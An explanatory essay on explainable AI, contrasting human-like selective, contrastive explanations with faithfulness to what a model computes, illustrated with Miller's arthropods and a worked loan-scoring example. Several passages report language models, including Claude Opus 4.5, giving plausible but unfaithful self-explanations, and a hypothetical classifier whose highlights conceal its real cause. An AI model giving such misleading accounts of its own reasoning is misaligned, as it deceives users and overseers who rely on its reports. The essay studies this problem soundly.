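# Human-like selective explanations and faithfulness to what an AI model computes

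## What do people expect of an explanation, and when is one faithful?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a high risk score, an image label, or a recommendation of one treatment over another. The largest of these systems compute with many billions of numbers, so no reader could follow the whole calculation, and an explanation has to shorten it. One popular proposal is to do this the way people do when they explain things to each other, by naming a cause or two, contrasting what happened with what might have happened instead, and telling the result as a story. But an explanation like this can satisfy its reader even if it describes the computation inaccurately.

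### Miller's four findings

The computer scientist Tim Miller argued at length for the human pattern in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019). He thought that AI researchers were designing explanations from their own hunches about what a good one looks like, while philosophers and psychologists had studied that question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and drew four findings from them. To illustrate the findings, he imagined a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by a few visible features. The spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings. The other three animals have six legs each. The beetle has two eyes and two wings, the bee has five eyes and four wings, and the fly has five eyes and two wings.

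People's explanations are, to begin with, contrastive. Someone who asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" usually has another answer in mind, say "beetle". Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and a good answer cites a difference between them: the animal has eight legs, and beetles have six. Change the foil and the answer changes too. If the program labels a picture "fly" and the user expected "beetle", the leg count is useless, because both have six; the program would have to cite the five eyes. This saves a lot of work. To explain "spider" with no foil at all, one would have to cite every cause of the label. (Some philosophers deny that every why-question hides a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal chain.)

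The second finding is that people's explanations are selective. Miller writes that people rarely expect an "actual and complete cause" of an event. They settle for one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, and their cognitive biases influence which ones. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a study in which Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate real explanations of historical, legal and public-health questions. The raters, however, tended to prefer explanations that gave several causes, which is still far fewer than a complete explanation would include.

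Third, people want causes and find statistics unsatisfying. Miller's example is a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. Explaining why most students got low marks would be better, and explaining why she got her own mark would be better still.

Finally, explanation is social, in that people fit an explanation to what the listener already believes. In one experiment Miller recounts, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes they thought the listener did not already know. Two listeners could therefore receive different but true explanations of the same event.

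Most of the experiments concern human conduct, accidents, illnesses and the like. Miller argues, but does not demonstrate, that their findings apply to machines, because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will expect the same sort of explanation from them. People want an explanation to be true or at least likely, but they often don't find the likeliest one best. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better when the goal is to win a user's trust.

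### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that language-processing researchers should distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

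An explanation can easily meet people's expectations without being faithful. In Miller's table, spiders differ from beetles in legs, eyes and wings. Suppose that the program counts only wings. Explaining the answer "spider" with "because it has eight legs" would then be true of the animal, contrastive, short, and what an entomologist would say, but it would misstate how the program reached its answer.

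*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a real case in which a language model judged the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" (Silva is a football midfielder) by choosing between two lettered options, "plausible" and "implausible". When B stood for "plausible", the model answered B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a skilled player like Silva could well take one. When B stood for "implausible", the model again answered B, but explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

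One pair of answers proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). But newer models show similar mismatches. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that explained its choice in a dilemma involving pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation by choosing to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. The paper's main result, however, is that on the whole such explanations help an observer predict what a model will do.

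An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine text classifiers built from two parts. A selector highlights some of the words in, say, a film review, and a predictor uses only those words to decide whether the review is favourable. By the usual standard, the highlighted words are a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. But training can produce a selector that decides the verdict itself and encodes it in the position of the highlighted words, near the beginning of the text for one verdict and near the end for the other. The reader then sees words with no apparent connection to the verdict.

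To find out whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions alone, without the words. On film reviews, it correctly predicted one system's verdicts 69% of the time and another's 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They add that the predictor may be using the positions, but that this result does not prove it.

If an explanation can seem good to people without being faithful, and be faithful without seeming good, then asking people whether it is good won't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights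 would have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

### Soundness, completeness and fidelity

An explanation can be unfaithful because it contains something false or because it leaves out something that mattered. *Soundness* is the extent to which an explanation's statements are true of the model, and *completeness* is the extent to which they cover everything that mattered to the output. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied the two separately in an experiment with a music recommender (*Too much, too little, or just right*, 2013). *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth", after the courtroom oath.

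For the program that counts wings, "because it has no wings" is a sound explanation of the label "spider". If the program also uses the number of eyes, the explanation is still sound but incomplete. The highlights in the film reviews are incomplete in the same way, because they correctly show which words reached the predictor but not how it used them. One could fairly object, then, that they were only ever partly faithful.

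A selective explanation is deliberately incomplete, but it can still be sound. No readable explanation of a complicated model could be fully complete, because, as Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an explanation completely faithful to the model's computation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original model. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same point and ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across tasks and kinds of input.

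The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the arthropod program can reach "spider" from the legs alone or from the eyes alone. An explanation that names only the legs does well on the first test and badly on the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes more generally that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of test partly determines which one looks more faithful. The underlying reason is that every test is a proxy, because, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts it, nobody can observe a model's decision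 process directly.

*Fidelity* is easier to measure, and people easily mistake it for faithfulness. Researchers often explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as how well the simple model, *c*, mimics the opaque one, *b*. In its plainest form this is a fraction:

fidelity = (number of test inputs *x* for which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) / (number of test inputs)

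The fraction doesn't measure how either model gets its answers. Suppose *b* tells spiders from beetles by counting wings, and *c* does it by counting legs. They agree on every picture of a whole specimen, so fidelity on those pictures is 100%, even though *c* doesn't describe how *b* works. The difference shows up when a beetle's wings are folded out of sight, because *b* then answers "spider" and *c* answers "beetle".

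Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin worked with, both correlate with race. A stand-in model could therefore imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule that cites race, and a defendant who read that rule would be misled about how the prediction was made. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts. Its journalists fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may well not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS is proprietary, and matching its outputs can't show whether it uses race.

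The same gap exists between language models. Researchers sometimes study an open model as a proxy for a closed one whose workings they cannot inspect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that matching predictions do not imply that the same parts of the input influenced both models most. Low fidelity is stronger evidence against an explanation than high fidelity is for it, because a stand-in that gives different outputs cannot be computing the same thing.

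The literature uses "fidelity", "completeness" and "faithfulness" loosely. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) treats soundness and completeness as the two measures of fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that other authors use "fidelity" or "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness. A high "fidelity" score may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

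### Where the explanation comes from

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after the model has given its output. Rudin's stand-in models are one example. Others are feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three forms. In a chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. In the second form, it names the words that mattered most. For example, after classifying the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, it might name "boring". In the third, it gives a counterfactual, such as that it would have answered "positive" if the review had said "great" instead of "boring".

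Miller's survey assumed that a system explaining its own decision would be certain of the causes and would only need to choose among them and present them well. Neither post-hoc methods nor language models can guarantee that certainty. A post-hoc method has to infer the causes from outside. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about how that process ran. They call the resulting explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

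Language models readily produce explanations that have a human form. For Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, three raters read GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of them. They judged 79 of these to be selective, in the sense of listing contributing factors, and 86 to contain illustrative elements such as examples. They found none misleading, but they were asked only whether an explanation argued for something wrong, and they couldn't see what had happened inside the model. Kunz and Kuhlmann hypothesize that language models pick up these habits from the many human explanations in their training text. The habits suit communication but are not evidence of insight into the model.

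Readers also cannot count on noticing what an explanation leaves out. Any causal explanation could be extended, and *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people judge one complete when they can fit it into a single mental model. On that theory, an explanation that omits the decisive cause may still feel complete if the rest is coherent to the reader. The worry about human-like explanations of AI is therefore that they can have everything that makes an explanation satisfying (a contrast, a cause or two, a fit with what the listener knows) without being faithful, that is, without giving a true account of what produced the output.

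## How can a good everyday explanation omit what decided the case?

Someone who knows exactly how a model reached its output can still leave out what decided it, just by explaining the way people normally do. People pick out a cause, compare the case with another and tell a story, and each of these habits discards information. The loss is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand.

A hypothetical lender adds up points and approves every application that scores 0 or more. The average applicant scores 9. One applicant scores −6, so the lender refuses her. The table shows her gains and losses relative to the average, and what would happen if one loss were removed and nothing else changed.

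| Factor | Points | Score without this loss | Decision without this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −8 | +2 | Approve |
| Debt | −5 | −1 | Refuse |
| Recent missed payment | −3 | −3 | Refuse |
| Income | +1 | – | – |

If any single factor decided her case, it was the postcode. It takes the most points off her score, and it is the only factor whose correction alone would get her the loan. However, an otherwise average application with the same postcode would still pass with a score of +1, and correcting both the debt and the missed payment would also bring her to +2.

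### Selecting a cause

The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré thought people choose sensibly and systematically which of an event's many conditions to call the cause. Cheng and Novick (1991) contrast their view with that of John Stuart Mill, who thought people were "capricious" about it. On Hart and Honoré's account, people call an abnormal condition, such as a faulty component, the cause, and treat a normal one, such as gravity, as merely enabling. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because it had faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the air, but every shuttle launches into oxygen, so only the seals seem to explain the explosion. Miller points out that people prefer this explanation even though the oxygen was a known cause and the seals only a likely one.

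In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) gave students a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car at a junction. In one version, Mr Jones left work at the usual time but took an unusual route. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. About sixty students read each version and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have done. In their first completions, 33 students changed the route when it was unusual, compared with 8 when it was normal. Sixteen changed the departure time when he had left early, compared with 2 when he had left at the usual time.

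In Kahneman and Tversky's study, nobody wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although he would have. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that when people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they don't change a continuous quantity from one arbitrary value to another. Many of a model's inputs are continuous quantities, such as the size of a debt, so an explanation that follows this habit could omit much of what decided the case.

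The students' answers also depended on whom they were thinking about, even though the crash had the same causes for both groups. In a version with more detail about the driver, 68% of those who took the part of his relatives removed him from the scene, mostly by keeping the car keys from him. Of those who took the part of Mr Jones's relatives, 28% removed the driver.

Kahneman and Tversky called these results preliminary. The results concern what people imagine changing, which may differ from what they would name as the cause. For example, relatively few students in the original experiment imagined removing the drugged driver, whose behaviour most people would blame. But Miller finds that people use much the same criteria to choose explanations, and his survey describes several more.

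Recency affects which event people single out. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked participants to imagine being a teacher choosing exam questions. They picked easier questions if they believed the students had already studied, apparently because they expected more blame when their own choice came last. Control also matters. Girotto and colleagues wrote about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Four things delayed him, including his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to mentally undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence, but they were less inclined to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him.

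Intention and social norms can also affect which explanations people prefer. Hilton and colleagues found that when ice on a road caused an accident, participants thought someone deliberately spraying the road was a better explanation than someone wetting it by accident, and they preferred either to a storm. In a similar story used by McCloy and Byrne, a man had several avoidable delays, and participants tended to name the inappropriate ones, such as stopping for a burger, as causes.

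An explainer with these habits would tell the applicant that the lender refused her because she recently missed a payment. A missed payment is unusual, recent, at least partly within her control, and a breach of what people expect of borrowers, whereas everyone has a postcode and plenty of people have debts. But the missed payment is the smallest of her three losses, and without it she would still score −3. These criteria depend on what is ordinary in people's lives, which has no fixed relation to the weights in a model, so they don't measure how far a factor moved the score. An explainer who learned that few applicants lose 8 points for their postcode might find hers abnormal too, but would have to look at the arithmetic first.

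Selecting causes by necessity gives an explanation closer to what the model did. Miller reports that several philosophers think people prefer a necessary cause to one that something else could have replaced. Suppose either of two mutations gives a beetle long wings, but only at certain temperatures. The temperature is then a better explanation than either mutation, even if we know which mutation the beetle has. If an explainer looked for the loss without which the applicant would have got her loan, they would find the postcode.

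Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a measure of responsibility. A cause's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. The refusal already depends on the postcode, so *N* is 0 and the postcode's responsibility is 1. The refusal would depend on the debt only if the missed payment were removed, so *N* is 1 and the debt's responsibility is 1/2. The missed payment likewise gets 1/2, although she lost 3 points for it and 5 for the debt. So even this measure doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because it counts changes, not points.

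People seem to be sensitive to responsibility in this sense. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams count triangles in pictures, and each team won or lost on its combined accuracy. They then asked the players how responsible each of them was for the result. The measure predicted the players' ratings better than a simple counterfactual test did. People can therefore pick out a decisive factor in everyday explanations, at least when they can see how the individual contributions combine, but the applicant can't see this.

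The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The missed payment took 3 points off the applicant's score, so "because you missed a payment" is true if it means only that the missed payment counted against her, though it omits two larger losses. But she may well conclude that she would have got the loan if she had paid on time, which is false. If the lender tells her this outright, the explanation is false too.

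### Choosing a contrast

The choice of contrast can remove the postcode from an explanation even if the explainer has no preference for unusual or controllable causes. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while someone from the World Health Organization may blame the government for not stocking enough food. Both can be right because they are comparing the famine with different things. The drought explains why India has a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of food reserves explains why India has a famine when other countries with a drought do not.

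*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes the rule behind this, Lipton's Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events leading up to not-Q. For example, a sprinter's steroid use explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat a rival who also took them.

Now suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour. He has the same postcode and gains the same point for income, but he has average debt and no missed payment, so he scores 9 − 8 + 1 = +2. Here P is her refusal and not-Q is his approval. The postcode lowered both scores by 8 points, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The correct answer is that she has more debt than he does and recently missed a payment. This accounts for the whole 8-point gap between their scores, but it omits the postcode,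 which was her largest loss.

The postcode returns to the explanation if the foil is a second successful applicant, who has the same debt, missed payment and income as the refused applicant but comes from an average postcode. She scores 9 − 5 − 3 + 1 = +2. The two applicants differ only in postcode, so the postcode is the entire explanation. The same refusal therefore has two correct contrastive explanations with no cause in common. If the lender chooses the comparison, it can explain the refusal correctly without ever mentioning postcodes.

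People tend to leave a shared cause of this kind in the background, as Hilton (1991) illustrates with the American decision to drop the atomic bomb. The war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for that decision, but the two countries were also at war in the imagined case in which the bomb was not dropped, so the war "has no explanatory value". Leaving it out does little harm when the listener already knows about the war. But an applicant who doesn't know that the lender scores postcodes can't fill in the missing cause, so she can't tell from the answer whether the postcode had the same effect on both applications or no effect on either.

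Lewis's theory of contrastive explanation, read literally, would allow the postcode as an explanation. He proposed that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. The applicant's own address would not have caused her neighbour's refusal. Lipton objects that this makes contrastive explanation too easy. India's lack of food reserves would not have caused a famine in Egypt, so it passes Lewis's test. But if Egypt had no reserves either, the lack of them can't explain why the famine struck India and not Egypt. Lipton seems right about what people want from a comparison, but his requirement excludes any shared cause, however large.

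Lipton regards this narrowing as an advantage. If the applicant asks only why the lender didn't approve her, the question has no single answer, because she could have got the loan either with a better postcode or with less debt and no missed payment. Comparing herself with the neighbour settles which answer she wants, because it holds fixed everything they share, including things she doesn't know they share. A full explanation of why a car emits black smoke would include many causes that the engine needs to run. Asking why it is smoking instead of running normally is more likely to lead a mechanic to the fault. Similarly, the comparison with the neighbour tells the applicant what she could change without moving house.

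The neighbour differs from the applicant in two ways, and Lipton leaves open how an explanation should handle several differences at once. An explainer used to selecting causes may give only one. *Contrastive Explanation* sets out a stricter test, due to Hesslow, in which giving the cause to the neighbour must lead to his refusal and taking it away from the applicant must lead to her approval. The missed payment meets only half of this test. It would have brought the neighbour down to −1, but without it the applicant would still have scored −3. The debt fails in the same way, and only the two together pass. So "your neighbour got the loan because, unlike you, he hadn't missed a payment" is incomplete, and it also falsely implies that the missed payment alone made the difference.

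### Telling a story

A lender trying to explain itself well might write, "You took on too much debt, then fell behind on a payment, and so we could not offer you a loan." This is easy to follow, but the model did not work through any such sequence. It added four numbers, and their order made no difference.

Miller reproduces a classification of causal chains that includes unfolding and temporal chains. In an unfolding chain, one event causes the next, as when flicking a switch sends a current to a lamp and the current lights it. In a temporal chain, events produce an outcome together and their order does not matter, as when two people win a game if both of their coins land heads. The factors in the loan score also produce it together, in no particular order, but the story wrongly describes them as an unfolding chain.

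That makes the story false in two ways if the applicant takes it as a description of the model. It implies that the debt lowered her score through the missed payment, but the model would have taken off 5 points for the debt even if she had paid every bill on time. It also implies that she would have been accepted if she hadn't missed the payment, but she would still have scored −3 and been refused. Her debt may have caused her to miss the payment, but the lender's model doesn't take that into account.

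Interactions cause a different problem. Suppose neither debt nor a missed payment lowers her total by itself, but the two together lower it by 8 points. Her total is still −6. Removing either one would now recover 8 points, so crediting each factor with what its removal would recover gives 16 points, twice the loss they caused together. Saying that the missed payment lowered her total by 8 points would omit the debt, without which it would have had no effect, and would be false as a general claim about missed payments.

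Kahneman and Tversky also hypothesised, but had not tested, that people build imagined scenarios around dramatic turning points and so underestimate what slow, incremental changes can bring about. If this is right, and if it extends to explanations of past events, people are more likely to mention a missed payment than a postcode, which isn't an event.

Researchers have done more to test whether people prefer simple, coherent explanations. According to the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, people accept an explanation more readily if it fits their existing beliefs, cites few causes and explains many things. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* describes ECHO, a program that implements the theory. By this theory, a loan applicant who already believes that lenders penalise missed payments, and has never heard of them scoring postcodes, would find an explanation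 that cites missed payments more coherent than a more accurate one that cites their postcode.

Read and Marcus-Newhall tested some of Thagard's predictions with a story about Cheryl, who is tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants rated pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms, above the combination of mononucleosis, a stomach virus and having stopped exercising. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, objected that this doesn't necessarily show a preference for simplicity, because three separate causes at once may be less likely than one. The participants' probability estimates implied that they were.

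She therefore separated simplicity from probability. Participants played a doctor on a planet of 750 aliens, one of whom had two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, while two other diseases could cause one each. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. In the next experiment, 144 participants also learned how many aliens had each disease. Fewer people chose the single disease as the pair of diseases became more likely, but over a third still chose it when the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease.

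Lombrozo put a figure on the bias. As a group, participants behaved as if they started out thinking the simpler explanation about four times as likely, and then used the frequencies correctly:

odds of choosing the single disease ≈ 4 × (probability of the single disease / probability of the pair)

When the pair was twice as likely, for instance, the odds were still 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, in favour of the single disease. She reads Thagard's theory as predicting that people will choose the simpler explanation whatever the frequencies, so the results only partly support it. She also found that people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation could then overestimate how common its cause was. Unambiguous evidence for the complex explanation could overcome the preference for the simple one.

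Applying the factor of four to the loan would be a mistake. *Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that studies of simplicity have often shown people several effects and had them choose among the possible causes. The lender already knows which causes were present, and those causes combined to produce one effect. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on something closer to the loan. People had only a modest preference for one cause over two when the two were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and with another causal structure they preferred the more complex explanation.

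People sometimes think an explanation is more likely when it includes an extra cause. In experiments that Miller describes, Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant. Participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry", although two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. But for failed actions, participants thought a single cause was the better explanation. An unsuccessful loan application might count as a failed action, but the experiments did not involve automated decisions.

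Counting all the causes may also be the wrong way to measure simplicity. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* defines simplicity by the number of *unexplained* causes. A list of the applicant's postcode, debt and missed payment has three. The lender's story has one, because in it the debt explains the missed payment. The story is simpler by this definition only because it omits the postcode, which was the largest loss, and adds a causal link that the model does not contain.

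## When is a simplified explanation acceptable?

Readers can easily fault the lender's explanation, which cites debt and a missed payment, because the whole calculation fits in a four-row table. For most AI systems, people have only simplified explanations and no such table to check them against. Some researchers see this as a reason to distrust the explanations. Others reply that scientists simplify all the time, and that people explain their own decisions no better.

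### The case against simplifying

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanation methods. A descriptive method produces the explanation that matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive method gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts shortening among the most common persuasive treatments, because researchers shorten explanations to help people trust and understand them.

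Herman worries that testing explanations on people could gradually lead researchers to tell users what they expect to hear, even if nobody intends to mislead them. Users trust and understand an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe, so users with a wrong picture of the model may prefer an explanation that repeats their mistake. Methods that score well in these tests get published, and other researchers copy them. Herman argues this without reporting an experiment.

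One of Herman's remedies is to do the two jobs separately. A researcher might first fit a decision tree 40 levels deep to the model, and only then cut everything below the tenth level to make it readable. Another is to write the users' expectations into the formula that the method minimises, as an extra penalty:

penalty = *C* × Σ (output the user expects − output the explanation predicts)²

The sum runs over the inputs, and *C*, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much users trust their own judgement over the explanation. The larger *C* is, the more the method favours explanations that agree with them. The penalty still biases the explanation towards what users believe, but researchers can at least see how strong the bias is. Herman admits that any influence researchers forget to include will still affect the explanation unnoticed.

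A short explanation can be descriptive rather than persuasive. Herman's definitions allow a format with a size limit, such as a tree of fewer than ten levels, and the explanation that matches the model most closely within that limit still counts as descriptive. So if the lender has room for only one factor, it can still choose the one that most affected the model's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal. People explain things for several reasons, including to teach, to assign blame, and to justify a decision. Justification is the explainer's goal. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right, even if it was. They therefore treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, and call pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue.

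In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The classifier wrongly marks the review as negative because of the word "Iran". But its designers trained it to highlight the words that people would give as reasons, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. So it highlights "disappointed", and the reader sees an innocent mistake without learning that the word "Iran" caused it.

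Nobody in this example intended to deceive. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that deceptive explanations can also come from technical limitations, users' cognitive biases and an organisation's priorities. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people are vulnerable even to explanations that follow the field's best practice, and demonstrate this in a user study.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept short explanations. In the design they recommend, the classifier processes the whole text and assigns a label. A second component then selects words that would lead the classifier to the same label on their own. The selection may omit some of what the classifier used, but the reader can rely on it as evidence for the label.

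Rudin wants to replace opaque models, at least for high-stakes decisions. She argues that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because only the model itself would be a perfectly faithful explanation. If a stand-in model agrees with the original 90% of the time, she says, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust the explanations or the model behind them. She also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In her main example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

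This argument is persuasive where such a model exists, but many developers think none exists for images and free text. The claim that 90% agreement justifies no trust is weaker, because anyone who can run both models can see where their outputs differ and withhold the explanation in those cases. Comparing outputs can't reveal the more serious errors, where the two models agree for different reasons.

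An interpretable model doesn't guarantee an honest explanation either. The lender gave a misleading explanation of a model that is simple enough to interpret. The advantage of such a model is that someone could catch the lender doing this.

### Explanations as scientific models

Explanations are never complete, and on Lewis's account of explanation they don't have to be. This justifies leaving out details, but not getting them wrong. A simpler model that stands in for the original leaves out details and is also inaccurate. For example, it may represent the original as a simple weighted sum when the original works quite differently.

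Philosophers also defend falsehoods in explanations, using examples from science. The ideal gas law assumes that the particles of a gas don't interact, although they do. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions barely affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature, and the false assumption makes this easy to see. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an *idealisation*.

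In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) discusses Will Fleisher's argument that some explanations of AI are idealisations too. His argument applies to LIME, a widely used method that makes small changes to an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them. The sum is simpler than the model, identifies the inputs that made a difference, and focuses on the pattern behind one decision. If physicists can learn about gases from a false model, users might learn about an AI system from a false model of it. Andrés Páez likewise argues that XAI should aim at users' understanding. On this view, an explanation isn't useless just because it must be wrong somewhere.

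Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) make the same comparison with science in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, but as a warning. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know this, whereas people given an explanation of an AI decision rarely know where it stops being accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that most current methods are, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading".

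They use Miller's arthropods to show that a single weight can't express the importance of wings, because that importance depends on how much the number of wings changes. Someone who has identified a bee by its six legs and four wings won't change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, because it has probably lost one. If it has two, they may decide it is a fly.

There is also no neutral way to measure a factor's contribution. Finding out how much a salary counted towards a loan decision requires comparing it with some other salary, and it is unclear which. With images, comparing each pixel with grey makes grey pixels seem to have no effect.

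Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations that are contrastive, selective and interactive, although all this might seem to support Rudin. One reason is that a counterfactual explanation can be exact. For example, a lender can check the claim "With this much less debt, you would have got the loan" by running the model itself, without a simpler model standing in for it.

However, the lender still chooses which counterfactual to give. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explainers may choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision, or that cite an acceptable factor, such as a postcode, that is a proxy for a legally protected one. They want anyone who explains a decision with an approximation to disclose the approximation's limits, including which cases it covers and why the explainer chose those cases.

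### Testing the loan explanation

Not every scientific idealisation succeeds. Sullivan's example is a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to motorways, and the simplification was later dropped. The gas law succeeds even though it also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why this simplification failed.

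Sullivan's working answer, taken from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is that a good idealisation distorts only what made no difference to the outcome. Her framework involves checking whether the explanation's purpose suits the situation, whether this kind of idealisation serves that purpose, whether the explanation passes a test for preserving what made the difference, and whether its wording misleads readers.

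Suppose first that the loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused her. Sullivan considers several tests for an explanation. One requires it to reproduce the model's output for every input, but an explanation that does this still may not be faithful to how the model computes that output. A looser test requires a rule to hold with some minimum probability. That may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but the applicant wants the actual reason she was refused.

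A third test, *elimination*, fits her question better. An explanation passes if removing any combination of the factors it treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged. In the loan example, removing a factor can mean setting it to the average, so that it adds or subtracts no points. The applicant scored −6 and needed 0, so an explanation passes if no such removal would raise her score to 0.

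| Factors named in the explanation | Highest score after removing unnamed factors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +7 | Fails |
| Postcode | +2 | Fails |
| Debt and missed payment | +2 | Fails |
| Postcode and debt | −3 | Passes |
| Postcode and missed payment | −1 | Passes |

Every explanation that passes the test includes the postcode, but the postcode alone isn't enough, because she would have got the loan if both the debt and the missed payment had been reset. The test leaves two short explanations tied and doesn't determine which to give. It also depends on the baseline, so different explanations might pass if removing a debt meant setting it to zero instead of to the average.

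Now suppose she wants to know how to get a loan next time. The lender could advise her to bring her debt down to the average and clear the missed payment from her record. This advice omits her largest loss, which comes from where she lives, but she may not be able to move. Sullivan allows advice to leave out the central reason for a decision, as long as the lender makes clear that the advice is not the reason.

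The advice must also hold in the real world, where a model's simplifications can do harm. The model scores debt and missed payments separately, but if the applicant spends all her savings on reducing her debt, she may miss another payment.

The lender's story fails to explain the refusal, but it is nearly right as advice. It includes both things she would have to change, though it suggests that paying on time alone would have been enough.

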